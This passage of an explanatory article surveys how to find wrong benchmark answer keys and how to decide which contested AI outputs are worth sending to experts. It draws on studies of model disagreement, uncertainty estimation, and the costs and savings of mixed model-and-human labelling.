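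A contradiction from a more accurate model is stronger evidence that the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and no model ever matches a wrong key. A model that solves 60% of the sound questions will contradict the key on 38% of all questions through its own mistakes and on 5% because the key is wrong, so wrong keys cause only 12% of its contradictions. A model that solves 98% of the sound questions will contradict the key by mistake on 1.9% of all questions, so wrong keys cause 72% of its contradictions.

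A physicist can check a disputed calculation line by line, so there is little danger that the specialists were merely swayed by the model's answer. That danger is greater in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined two collections of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. Earlier annotators had marked whether each summary contained a "hallucination", a claim that the article doesn't support. Two AI models judged the same summaries and quoted any unsupported words. A summary became a candidate for review whenever a model disagreed with the original label or with the other model. Two people reviewed all 41 candidates from QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 from SummEval.

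These two adjudicators were computer scientists with no specialist knowledge of the articles' subjects and no experience of judging hallucinations. They saw the original label and the models' reasons before deciding, and each used their own definition of hallucination. Working separately, they agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C summaries and 83% of the SummEval ones.

When both models disagreed with the original label, the final decision agreed with the models in 71% of the QAGS-C cases and 87% of the SummEval cases. The SummEval cases include 34 summaries that three expert annotators had all given full marks for consistency. Both models found an unsupported claim in each of these summaries, and the final decision agreed with them in all 34 cases.

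Checking a quoted phrase against a news article requires care but no special training, so computer scientists may well have been qualified to judge many of these cases. But nobody reviewed the same summaries without seeing the models' reasons, so we can't tell how many decisions came from better evidence and how many from persuasion.

The tie-break also favoured the models. The adjudicators discussed the summaries on which they differed. If they still couldn't agree, the label was decided by a majority of five: their own two labels, the two models' and the original. The adjudicators' labels cancelled out, so whenever both models disagreed with the original label, the models' label was chosen. The results are good evidence that the original labels contained oversights, but weaker evidence of how many.

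### Errors that the models share

An audit that starts from models' disagreements will miss a wrong key if every model makes the same mistake, for example by reading an ambiguous question the way its author did. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call their counts a lower bound.

There are several reasons to expect such cases. Some of the physicists who wrote problems for *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to help solve them, so a model's mistake could have entered the key. Models can also memorise a faulty key. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its staff had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. Gema and colleagues found that some models matched the key at least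 as often on faulty law and logic questions as on sound ones, which they also take as possible evidence of memorisation.

When a test is too lenient, a bad repair passes, so the fault never shows up as a model failure. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, and it doesn't list lenient tests among the main faults. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro used a filter that examined the tests as well as the models' attempts, and it found lenient tests in 4% to 9% of all tasks. The benchmarks differ, but the comparison suggests that choosing items by model failure hides this kind of fault.

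Atasoy and colleagues treated the original label as correct whenever both models agreed with it, which happened for 83% of the QAGS-C summaries and 85% of the SummEval ones. No adjudicator checked those labels, and the models' improved scores depend partly on them.

Auditors who check only suspicious questions can estimate how many faults they have missed by also checking a random sample of the rest. Suppose strong models' answers differ from the key on 150 of 1,000 questions, and experts find faults in 60 of these. The auditors then check a random 100 of the other 850 and find two more. That suggests about 17 faults among the 850 and about 77 in total. The estimate is rough, because two faults in 100 are compatible with anything from 2 to 60 among the 850. Gema and colleagues chose all their questions at random, so they didn't need a separate sample, but they had to check many sound questions.

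### Agreement and correctness

The instructions for HLE asked for answers "accepted by domain experts". That is a sensible thing to ask of contributors, but expert acceptance doesn't make an answer correct. The physicists' original solutions were already wrong before they found the errors in the calculations and changed their minds.

Some audits only replace one expert opinion with another, which is why the reason for a correction matters more than the number of people who support it. In one of HLE's mathematics questions, the answer key was a general formula. Zhai and colleagues worked out small cases one by one and found that the formula gave the wrong values. Anyone with the necessary mathematics can repeat that check, and the formula would still be wrong however many people voted for it. Zhai and colleagues likewise do not accept agreement among the AI models as proof that an answer is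 right.

Agreement is still evidence, and it is stronger when there are more answers to choose from. Two guessers will both match the key on a quarter of yes-or-no questions, but on only one in 16 of GPQA's four-option questions. So two specialists who independently choose GPQA's keyed answer are more convincing than two who both mark an AI answer "safe". But experts can share a mistake. Three reviewers had approved each of the 82 faulty programming problems. They may all have missed the same kind of fault because they were judging whether the tests looked reasonable and didn't have hundreds of failed attempts to examine.

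Expert agreement can settle a question of convention. Whether oganesson counts as a noble gas depends on how chemists use the term, so if they all applied it to the whole column of the periodic table, oganesson would be a noble gas. Their agreement about how much oganesson there was on Earth in 2002 would only be evidence, because the amount doesn't depend on what chemists think.

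## Telling resolvable from irresolvable disagreement before an expert looks

The benchmark auditors learned which questions had wrong answer keys and which were ambiguous only after experts had worked through them. An evaluator with thousands of contested AI outputs would like to know sooner which disagreements an expert could settle. Vote counts alone aren't enough to tell, because lay raters may split five to five on the ibuprofen answer, which a doctor could settle, and also on the best length for the necklace answer, which no specialist could.

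The evaluator therefore needs to predict whether experts would settle a disagreement. Many researchers instead predict how much raters will disagree, which is easier. Even a perfect prediction of that amount would give the ibuprofen and necklace answers the same score.

Most studies of this problem report an AUROC, which is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. But "positive" can mean that a model was wrong, that a crowd disagreed or that doctors disagreed, so a high AUROC in one study may provide little evidence about experts.

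### Asking the raters or a model

The easiest signal to collect is the raters' own opinion of why they disagree. In Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, the "expertise needed" tick was somewhat informative, but workers gave it only after arguing. Raters also often don't know what knowledge they lack. For example, one who can't program and thinks the MD5 code is fine has no reason to ask for a security engineer, and one who has never heard of a cut-off for fever may say that the answer depends on taste.

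A specialist may be less likely to settle a disagreement that divides raters by age or nationality, although such groups can also differ in what they know. Jafari and colleagues cite a collection of safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted disagreement.

An evaluator could instead ask a language model whether an item has a definite answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examines a related judgment, whether an automatic verifier can check a given condition on an AI agent's work. Different models confidently gave opposite answers, and the same model reversed its answer when the wording changed but the meaning didn't.

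Two readers of "Berlin decided" can each be certain of a different reading, so real ambiguity wouldn't necessarily have made the models unsure together, contrary to what the paper argues. The reversals are better evidence that the models were unreliable, because rewording a condition without changing its meaning shouldn't change whether a verifier can check it. The paper accepts that some conditions have no definite answer, and points out that one model's confident verdict is worthless for those too.

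### A stronger model in place of the expert

Another approach uses a small model in place of the lay rater and a larger one in place of the expert. If the small model's uncertainty is high and the larger model's is low, the larger model presumably contains information that resolves the small model's uncertainty, so that uncertainty was epistemic.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, applied this distinction to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts one at a time. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model's uncertainty about the next token comes from missing knowledge. "Vänern is" has many possible continuations, so the next token would be uncertain even with complete knowledge of the lake.

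One study ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Wikipedia articles created after its training data ended. It selected tokens for which the model's predictions had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to choosing among four to eight equally likely options. It then ran a larger LLaMA model on the same text. If the larger model's entropy on a token was close to zero, the study classed the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, the study classed the uncertainty as "aleatoric-like".

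Finally, they trained a simple classifier to predict these classes from the small model's internal activations, without access to the larger model.

| Text | AUROC with LLaMA 30B as the larger model | AUROC with LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |

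The classifier had trained only on Wikipedia, so it had learned something that carries over to other kinds of text. The small model's entropy alone gave an AUROC of just 0.54, partly because every token was selected from the same narrow band of entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues also left out tokens on which the larger model was moderately sure. When they included these tokens, accuracy on Wikipedia fell from about 85% to about 75%.

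They also tried a method that needs no larger model. They inserted one of the small model's guesses into a copy of the text, gave the model the copy followed by the original, and checked whether it repeated the guess. The idea is that the model will repeat the guess if it lacks the relevant fact, but not if it has learned that many continuations are possible. This gave an AUROC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but was close to chance for Pythia, another family of models.

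All of these scores measure how well the small model's behavior predicts the larger model's confidence, not whether the larger model was right or its uncertainty was irreducible. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their aleatoric-like class also contains facts that neither model has learned. They tried to build a test with known answers by asking for the author of a book (one right answer) or for a book by an author (several), but couldn't produce a varied enough set of questions. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) might help identify what the large model hasn't learned. It estimates a large model's epistemic uncertainty from how much several small models differ from one another and from the large one.

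An earlier experiment did check the larger model's answers. In *Predicting on the Edge*, Narayan, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared versions of the language model T5 with 60 million and 3 billion parameters on tasks such as classifying film reviews. The larger model improved most on the items where the smaller one was least sure. Often, the largest group among these most uncertain items was the one that only the larger model got right. On many other items the larger model did no better, even where the smaller one made many mistakes, and on some it did worse.

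For toxic comments on Wikipedia, using a small model and sending only the 15% of comments with the most uncertain predictions to a large model was more accurate than using the large model for everything. Narayan and colleagues also trained each small model several times. Disagreement among the retrained copies was an even better predictor of where the larger model would help.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) cites this result to support the view that larger models tend to have less epistemic uncertainty. But in the experiments behind the result, an answer counted as right if it matched the dataset's label. In one task, the models had to guess from the text of a review how many stars the customer gave a video game. A larger model may guess better, but that doesn't mean an expert on video games could settle a dispute about what rating the game deserved.

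### When the larger model is confident and wrong

The argument for using a stronger model as a stand-in assumes that confidence reflects knowledge. Two studies from 2026 examine cases where it doesn't.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, had five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer the same questions several times. They measured how much each model's answers differed in meaning from one another, and how much more they differed from the other models' answers. Suppose a model's own answers have an average similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to other models' answers is only 0.40. Hamidieh and colleagues call the difference within the model (1 − 0.95 = 0.05) aleatoric and the extra difference between models (0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55) epistemic.

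In the 5% of cases where the models were most consistent with themselves, wrong answers differed significantly more from other models' answers than right ones did. Disagreement between models was the most useful signal on tasks with a single correct answer, which makes sense because two models can write different but equally good summaries.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a check that takes less work. They run one model's answer through a second model and measure how improbable the words are under the second model. In their example, Llama 3 8B wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns that answer a low probability. On MMLU, this signal identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy.

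On MMLU, the difference in ability between the checking model and the model it checked had almost no relation to how well the signal worked, though a stronger checker did help on open-ended trivia. An evaluator worried about confident mistakes might therefore get more from a model by a different developer than from a bigger model in the same family. But a poor match between two models can also mean that the question is unclear. Gorbett and Jana suggest using the signal to find "hard or ambiguous examples", so it can't separate errors that an expert could correct from ambiguity that would remain after expert review.

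The models in both experiments were small, and much stronger ones now exist. When GPT-6 Astra led physicists to correct their own solutions, it was right every time. Such a model can stand in for a physicist far better than LLaMA 65B could for an encyclopedia. But the physicists' problems were calculations with checkable answers, so this doesn't show that the model's confidence means the same thing on questions of definition or taste.

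### When the larger model has learned the majority view

A larger model may also be confident because it has learned what most people would say. For example, nearly all the crowd workers labelled the sentence pair that adds "said the report" as "entailment", but a linguist would label it "neutral". A large model trained on crowd labels could be very confident in "entailment". If a smaller model is uncertain, the method would class that uncertainty as epistemic and resolve it with the crowd's answer instead of the linguist's.

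No experiment here measures how often this happens. The nearest evidence comes from Nakamura and colleagues, whose crowd workers disagreed more on political texts that language models also disagreed on. The Gini impurity of the workers' labels was 0.14 higher for the texts on which models agreed least than for those on which they agreed most. The models may have learned where people disagree, or the texts may be harder for everyone. In either case, a model's confidence partly indicates that most people would agree, which doesn't show that experts know something the crowd doesn't.

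The larger model can therefore mislead an evaluator in two ways.

| | An expert could settle the item | An expert couldn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger model is confident** | Correct signal, though the model's answer may be wrong | False alarm: the model has learned a popular view or a habit of the dataset |
| **Larger model is unsure** | Missed: the expert knows something the model doesn't | Correct signal |

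Suppose experts could settle 60 of 100 contested items, and the larger model is confident on 80% of those and on 40% of the rest. It would be confident on 64 items, and experts could settle 48 of them, or 75%, which is a useful improvement on the 60% for all contested items. But experts could also settle 12 of the 36 items on which the model was unsure, and an evaluator who assumed that experts couldn't settle any of those 36 would miss these 12.

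Those 12 items are also where an expert is most valuable. If the larger model is confident and right, the evaluator may be able to use its answer instead of calling an expert. The method works best when the model already has the expert's knowledge and is least reliable when only the expert has it.

### Disagreement between models

Models can disagree even when each is confident, and their disagreement may reveal a gap in the instructions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used such disagreements to decide what to ask experts. Two education researchers with long experience of teaching mathematics had written a codebook of 29 labels for what tutors do in lessons, plus a label for remarks that fit none of them. Six language models from different companies applied an early version of the codebook to 6,595 tutor remarks.

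He et al. scored each remark by the entropy of the six models' votes, divided by its maximum, log₂ 6. If all six models choose different labels, the score is 1. An even split between two labels scores 0.39, while a 4–1–1 vote scores 0.48, because entropy also tends to rise with the number of different labels. An evaluator who ranked items by this score alone would put the 4–1–1 vote above the even split, although the even split may be a clearer sign of a missing rule.

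The researchers then tried three ways of using the experts' time. In the first, a model proposed changes to the codebook and the experts edited them. In the second, a model turned the disagreements into questions, such as where one label ends and a similar one begins, and the experts answered without seeing the remarks. In the third, the experts labelled disputed remarks and explained their choices without seeing the models' votes. In the second and third, a model then used the experts' answers or explanations to rewrite the codebook.

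The table shows how often the six models' combined labels matched the experts' on 4,032 other remarks. The last column gives an F1 score for the ten labels on which the models disagreed most. F1 penalises both missed and mistaken uses of a label and has a maximum of 1. Where He and colleagues tested several versions, the table gives the best one.

| Codebook | Accuracy | F1 on the most disputed labels |
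|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | 0.295 |
| A model revises it alone | 53.1% | 0.323 |
| Experts edit a model's revisions | 53.7% | 0.346 |
| Experts answer questions | 60.5% | 0.526 |
| Experts label disputed remarks and explain | 64.9% | 0.568 |
| Experts' own final version, after six months | 57.8% | 0.429 |

Each expert spent about three hours answering questions or labelling remarks. The models couldn't remove their disagreements by studying them, but the experts' input removed some, which is good evidence that part of the disagreement was resolvable. Most of what the experts supplied was probably convention, since they had created the labels and were deciding the boundaries between them.

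The experiment doesn't show which individual disagreements an expert could settle. Each expert labelled a separate set of 60 remarks, so no remark has independent opinions from both. He and colleagues also didn't give the experts a random set of remarks for comparison, so the gain may have come more from the experts' explanations than from the choice of remarks. The same two experts supplied the scoring labels and had already spent six months on the project. Their final codebook may still serve human readers better than the ones that models rewrote for models.

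In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) look at a model's reasons as well as its votes. They had one model judge 1,000 online comments from a hate-speech collection five times each, with instructions to emphasise in turn harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each time, the model decided whether to keep or remove the comment and gave its reasons. They then measured how similar the reasons were and sorted the comments into four groups.

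| Reasons | Decisions | Proposed meaning | Comments | Average disagreement among human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | At least 4 of 5 agree | Suitable for an automatic decision | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | At least 4 of 5 agree | A stable conclusion | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Split 3–2 | A conflict of values | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Split 3–2 | Missing context, ambiguity or noise | 635 | 0.73 |

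If the proposed meanings of the groups are right, more context might settle many disputes in the last row, while those in the third would need somebody to choose between values. But the experiment only tested whether the groups predict how much human annotators disagree. The signal picked out the most disputed quarter of comments with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the entropy of the five votes. No professional moderator or other expert judged the comments, so the result can't show that an expert would settle any of the disputes.

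The comparison makes the method look better than it is, even at predicting crowd disagreement. Five yes-or-no votes can have only three levels of entropy, and 762 of the 1,000 comments had the same 3–2 split, so vote entropy could not rank those comments against each other. The first row also fits poorly with the proposed meanings, because people disagreed more about the comments supposedly suitable for automation than about those in the second row, though 41 comments are too few to settle the matter.

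One comment in the third group complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying what "we" had built. The versions that emphasised harm and community norms favoured removing it, while those that emphasised free expression and the law favoured keeping it. The disagreement looks like a conflict of values, but it may also have arisen because it was unclear who "these people" were. In that case, somebody who had seen the rest of the conversation might have settled the dispute by explaining. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method can't determine which explanation is correct.

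### Features of the item

The last kind of signal comes from the item, before anyone has voted. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians. A model that used features such as the reply's length and the criterion's wording reached an AUROC of 0.58. Another used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and scored 0.485, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement depends on how a particular reply relates to a particular criterion, which neither text shows on its own.

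Prediction worked better on photographs of the retina. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict whether doctors would disagree about the severity of diabetic retinopathy, with an AUROC of 0.78. Having few graders can't explain HealthBench's lower result, because most of the photographs also had only one to three grades. Eye doctors grade every photograph on the same five-point scale, whereas the HealthBench cases combine many questions and criteria.

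Raghu and colleagues also show why a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether experts will disagree. Suppose two patients have identical photographs but different medical histories, and doctors who see the histories all call the first patient healthy and the second sick. A model that sees only the photographs can do no better than give each patient a 50% chance of being sick, so its uncertainty is at a maximum even though the doctors agree. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained a network directly on doctors' disagreement. This predicted disagreement better than training a network to predict the grade and then measuring its uncertainty.

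They then tested the network on photographs that many doctors, mostly specialists, had graded individually. A panel of three had also discussed each photograph until they agreed on a grade. The network predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether the majority's grade would differ from the panel's. It also ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades were from the panel's, about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades.

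This comes closest to predicting what further expert work would change. One photograph had received a wide range of grades and another had caused no disagreement, yet the panel agreed that neither showed disease. But every photograph in the test ended with a consensus grade, so the test included no recorded disagreement that the experts couldn't resolve.

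## Deciding which contested AI outputs to send to experts

No signal reliably shows which disagreements an expert could settle, but a rough estimate of the chance is enough for an evaluator to decide whether a review is worth its price.

### What a review is worth

Let p be the chance that a contested item is expert-resolvable. If it is, the review replaces a default label, such as the crowd's majority, with a more accurate one. If it isn't, assume for now that the review gains nothing. The net value of a review is then

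p × (expert accuracy − default accuracy) × cost of a wrong label − cost of the review

Suppose that on resolvable items, the expert is right 90% of the time and the default label is right 50% of the time. If a wrong label costs $200 and a review costs $30, reviewing a resolvable item saves an average of 0.4 × $200 = $80 before the cost of the review. A review is therefore worth buying when p, the probability that the item is resolvable, is above 30/80, or 0.375.

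Suppose the evaluator has 100 contested answers about drug interactions, where p is 0.7, and 100 disputes about which of two answers has the better length, where p is 0.2. On average, a review gains $26 ($56 − $30) in the first group and loses $14 in the second.

| Items reviewed | Net result |
|---|---|
| The 100 drug answers | +$2,600 |
| All 200 items | +$1,200 |
| The 100 items with the highest vote entropy, if every item split 5–5 | +$600 on average |
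| The 100 items with the highest vote entropy, if the drug answers split 6–4 and the others 5–5 | −$1,400 |

All the entropies in the third row are equal, so the evaluator picks at random. In the last row, the evaluator spends the whole budget on the wrong group.

Ranking items by a model's uncertainty can be just as wasteful. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) imagine a model that is confident but always wrong on one group of items, and unsure but always right on another. An evaluator who sends the uncertain items to experts pays them to label the whole second group without correcting any errors.

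With a fixed budget, the evaluator should rank reviews by gain per dollar instead of net value. A budget of $2,400 buys either 80 reviews that cost $30 and gain $56 each, or 30 reviews that cost $80 and gain $120 each. Each expensive review has a higher net value ($40 compared with $26), but the cheap reviews gain $4,480 in total, compared with $3,600 for the expensive ones.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank AI answers for review by multiplying the chance that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could fix it and how serious the error is, then dividing by the cost. They tested the ranking on 720 answers to finance and science questions, half of them deliberately wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone caught about 142 wrong answers, and the full ranking caught 144. But the evidence supplied a clear correction for only about 43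 of the answers caught by risk alone, compared with 102 of those caught by the full ranking.

The size of that gain partly follows from the design. No person reviewed the answers, and Park and colleagues used fixed rules that always treated wrong numbers as fixable and never treated overstated claims that way. The full ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. The measure doesn't count the benefit of blocking a dangerous answer, which a reviewer can do even without being able to correct it.

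### What the rule leaves out

The harm caused by a wrong label is often the hardest quantity to estimate. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) estimates it from the customers a business would lose through undetected errors. That may capture the company's loss, but it can miss harm to users, since someone harmed by bad advice about ibuprofen may not cancel their subscription. A single figure also hides the difference between labeling a dangerous answer safe and labeling a safe one dangerous.

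The rule also assigns no value to learning that experts are divided. That knowledge can be useful because the evaluator can drop the item from a benchmark or stop training a model on a label nobody can defend. If an expert can recognise an open question and that information is worth $20, a review in the second group is worth 0.2 × $80 + 0.8 × $20 − $30 = $2, compared with a loss of $14 under the original rule. The threshold for p falls from 0.375 to about 0.17.

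Finally, the rule values each item separately, although one review can settle many. If 100 answers all depend on whether the same two drugs interact, a $30 call to a doctor could be worth up to $8,000 (100 × $80). Even with p at 0.2, the expected gain is $1,600. The evaluator should therefore group items that depend on the same fact before deciding which ones are too expensive to review.

### Running a pilot

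The evaluator can estimate p with a small pilot.

1. Sort the contested items into types by subject, by the question the raters answered and by the likely cause of the disagreement.
2. Draw a random sample of each type and give every item in it to at least three experts. They work independently, give reasons, and may say that information is missing or that a rule is unclear.
3. Estimate p for each type.
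4. Send experts the remaining items of each type for which a review is worth its cost.

Experts often agree by chance when they guess, so the share of unanimous verdicts does not directly estimate p, the share of items that experts can resolve. With two labels and three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time on resolvable items, the experts are unanimous on 73% of those items. If they guess at random on the rest, they are unanimous on 25% of them, so the overall share of unanimous verdicts is 0.25 + 0.48p.

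Suppose the pilot covers 50 items of each type. If the experts are unanimous on 30 items of one type, the estimate of p is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.48, or about 0.73. If they are unanimous on 17 of the other type, the estimate is about 0.19. Both estimates have a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so the first type is probably worth reviewing, but the second could still be above the threshold of 0.375.

At $30 a review, the pilot costs $4,500 for each type. If p is 0.2 for the second type, skipping expert review saves $14 an item, so the pilot pays for itself only after about 320 more items. A pilot is therefore worth running when there are thousands of contested outputs, but not when there are a few dozen.

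The experts' reasons matter as much as their labels. If they say that the answer depends on how well the user's kidneys work, the evaluator should send the item back for that detail. If they can't tell whether "Berlin decided" refers to a place or a government, the item should go to whoever wrote the labelling rules. One clarification of the rules can cover many later items. In a project on Chinese policy documents described by He and colleagues, three experts spent three months refining the rules, each labelling about 500 paragraphs a week. Language models then applied the rules to 3.3 million paragraphs, more than 150 times as many as the experts had labelled.

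In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a similar procedure on the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma. Researchers need to know how many successive courses of treatment, or "lines of therapy", each patient has had, but the records rarely include the reason a drug changed. GPT-5-mini judged whether each change began a new line, and Oni and colleagues compared its decisions with clinicians' decisions.

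The model's errors clustered in a few types of change. It was wrong on 3 of 488 switches to a different class of drug, but on 8 of 17 cases in which the same kind of two-drug treatment appeared again. A repeat might mean that the patient had taken a break or that the cancer had returned.

Oni and colleagues estimate the chance that a clinician would overturn each type of decision as

(decisions overturned + 4 × prior) / (decisions reviewed + 4)

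The prior depends on how consistently clinicians have judged that type of change. With a prior of 0.5 and one reversal in 16 reviews, the estimate is 3/20, or 15%. Clinicians review the patients whose decisions have the least support, and the estimates are then updated before the next round.

| Patients reviewed first | Share reviewed before errors remained in only 5% of patients |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 81.9% |
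| Those with the lowest confidence reported by the model | 62.2% |
| Those with the least support from earlier reviews | 44.6% |
| Those known to contain an error | 29.8% |

These figures come from simulations in which Oni and colleagues could see the true number of remaining errors. A real evaluator would have to rely on the method's own estimate, which typically reached 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 56% of the patients. The simulation also treats the clinicians' decisions as correct. It shows which decisions clinicians would change, but not whether a second clinician would agree, so it estimates something slightly different from p. Giving a sample of the repeated treatments to three clinicians would show how often they agree.

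### Checking items on which everyone agrees

The evaluator should also send experts a random sample of the items the crowd agrees on, because a whole crowd can make the same mistake. The sample is mainly for finding types of item on which agreement is unreliable. If a unanimous crowd is right 96% of the time and an expert 90%, automatically replacing the crowd's labels with the expert's would make the labels less accurate.

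Agreement between models can be more reliable for some labels than for others. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports that two models were relatively reliable when they agreed that a patient could manage at home, but not when they agreed that a clinician should see the patient urgently. An audit that pooled these labels could miss the unreliability of the urgent ones if most messages were about minor complaints.

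Ranking by visible uncertainty also misses some errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares ways of choosing 20% of a model's financial answers for review. For two small models, a classifier that read the model's internal activations caught 6 to 7 percentage points more of the errors than the best combination of output signals, but for a third model it caught no more. A random sample needs no access to a model's activations and can reveal errors that both methods miss.

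The sample must be large enough to be informative. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, had pairs of AI models transcribe old French medical directories, accepted the text when both models agreed, and sent disagreements to people. A check of 60 accepted entries found no errors, which is encouraging but compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

The person checking may also repeat the models' mistake. In an earlier test on a single page, three of Yi's four models read the word "Taibout" as "Taitbout". The fourth misread it differently, and the person who settled the disagreement also chose "Taitbout". Another reader of the same faint print might make the same mistake, so a clearer copy of the page would be a better check than a second reader.

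### What mixed labelling has saved

Candès and colleagues combine cheap labels from a model with expert ones while limiting errors. The model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts label a random sample, which the evaluator uses to estimate how many errors would remain if experts labeled every item above a given score. The evaluator then chooses a cut-off score that keeps the error rate below a limit, such as 5%, with 95% probability.

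A fixed cut-off is less dependable. When experts labelled every item for which GPT-4o's stated uncertainty was at least 10%, 10.1% of the labels were still wrong for headlines about global warming, compared with 3.0% for political bias in news articles.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a middle tier in *HyPAC*. A fast model handles the easiest items, a slower reasoning model handles the harder ones, and a person handles the rest. They tested this on general knowledge, mathematics, logic and programming.

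| Method | Saving with errors held to about 5% |
|---|---|
| Candès and colleagues, GPT-4o and experts on three text tasks | 14% to 28% of expert labels |
| Candès and colleagues, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and experts on political bias | 42% of expert labels |
| Zeng and colleagues, two models and a person on five benchmarks | 46% to 86% of the labelling cost |

On political bias, one model alone had saved only 14% and the other only 8%. Candès and colleagues trained a program to choose between the two models for each article and to re-estimate the uncertainty, so the gain could have come from either step.

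Zeng and colleagues calculated the savings in the last row by assuming that a human label costs as much as 32,768 tokens of model output, which is far less than most specialists charge. With a realistic price, the same division of work would save a larger share of the cost. However, they took the "human" labels from the benchmark's answer key, so those labels were always correct.

Both methods treat the expert's label as the truth, which matters for contested items because experts may disagree on them. Suppose two experts would disagree on 20% of a dataset. Labels that differ from the first expert's on at most 5% of items must differ from the second's on at least 15%. The guarantee is valid, but only for agreement with the expert the evaluator hired.

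An evaluator can also collect fewer crowd labels. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predict which raters are likely to disagree with the majority on an image and cancel those assignments. In simulations, this removed 35% of the repeated labels while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority labels. This works well if the evaluator needs only the majority label. But the cancelled votes are disproportionately dissenting, so a contested item can look settled without them. An evaluator who uses split votes to find items for experts should collect every vote on at least a random sample of items.

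Sometimes the evaluator needs only an AI system's average score. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, have a cheap rater score everything and an expert score a random share, then use the expert's scores to correct the cheap rater's bias. They prove that the best share for the expert is

√[(c / C) × E / (V − E)]

where c and C are the costs of a cheap and an expert rating, E is the cheap rater's mean squared error and V is the variance of the expert's scores. If a cheap rating costs 1% of an expert one and E is a fifth of V, the expert should score 5% of the items. By their formulas, this gives the same precision as using only the expert for about 29% of the price. If E is nearly as large as V, the cheap rater isn't worth using at all.

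When some items are much harder than others, the expert should score more of the ones the cheap rater is likely to get wrong. But a precise average doesn't show whether any particular answer is safe, so this method can't replace reviews of individual items.

### When the numbers change

An estimate of p can go out of date as models improve. Suppose experts could settle 60 of 100 contested items, and a new model correctly settles 45 of those 60 without help. Experts can then settle only 15 of the 55 items still contested, so p has fallen from 0.60 to 0.27. Expert reviews that were worth buying before the new model now lose money, even though the experts are as good as before.

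Raters change too. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people who may rely on an AI assistant when they label. If they all copy the same assistant, their votes will agree more often even though the questions are no easier. The paper proposes a payment scheme that gives people a reason to check the assistant's answers, in part by making the assistant deliberately wrong on some randomly chosen tasks. The evaluator should also repeat the pilot on a few new items every month, and whenever the model or the rater pool changes.

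Usable labels can also cost more than the nominal fee. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but could use only some of the work, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33, more than the $68.75 that students had cost in a pilot.

Recruiting experts and waiting for their reviews adds to the cost of using them. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that crowd workers finished each study within two days, while students took several weeks, and it warns that experts' limited availability would make large-scale labelling difficult. If recruitment and delays raise the cost of a review from $30 to $50, the threshold for p rises from 0.375 to 0.625. Because the price of human labelling varies so much, *CrowdAgent* (2025) compares its mix of models and people with fully manual labelling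 under five pricing schemes, and finds a substantial saving under each.

An evaluator may still have to decide what to do with an item that divides experts. Suppose three of ten doctors call an answer unsafe and seven call it safe, and the evaluator assigns a loss of 100 to publishing a dangerous answer and 1 to blocking a safe one. If the evaluator treats the votes as a 30% chance of danger, the expected loss is 30 for publishing and 0.7 for blocking, so blocking is clearly better. An evaluator who had stored only the majority label, "safe", would probably publish.

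It is therefore better to store the label as a distribution, here 70% safe and 30% unsafe. An LLM judge that gives similar odds should then score better than one that is certain either way. But the votes aren't always a good estimate of the danger. If all ten doctors agree on the risk but disagree about how much is acceptable, the evaluator needs a published policy on risk.

### When the model knows more than the expert

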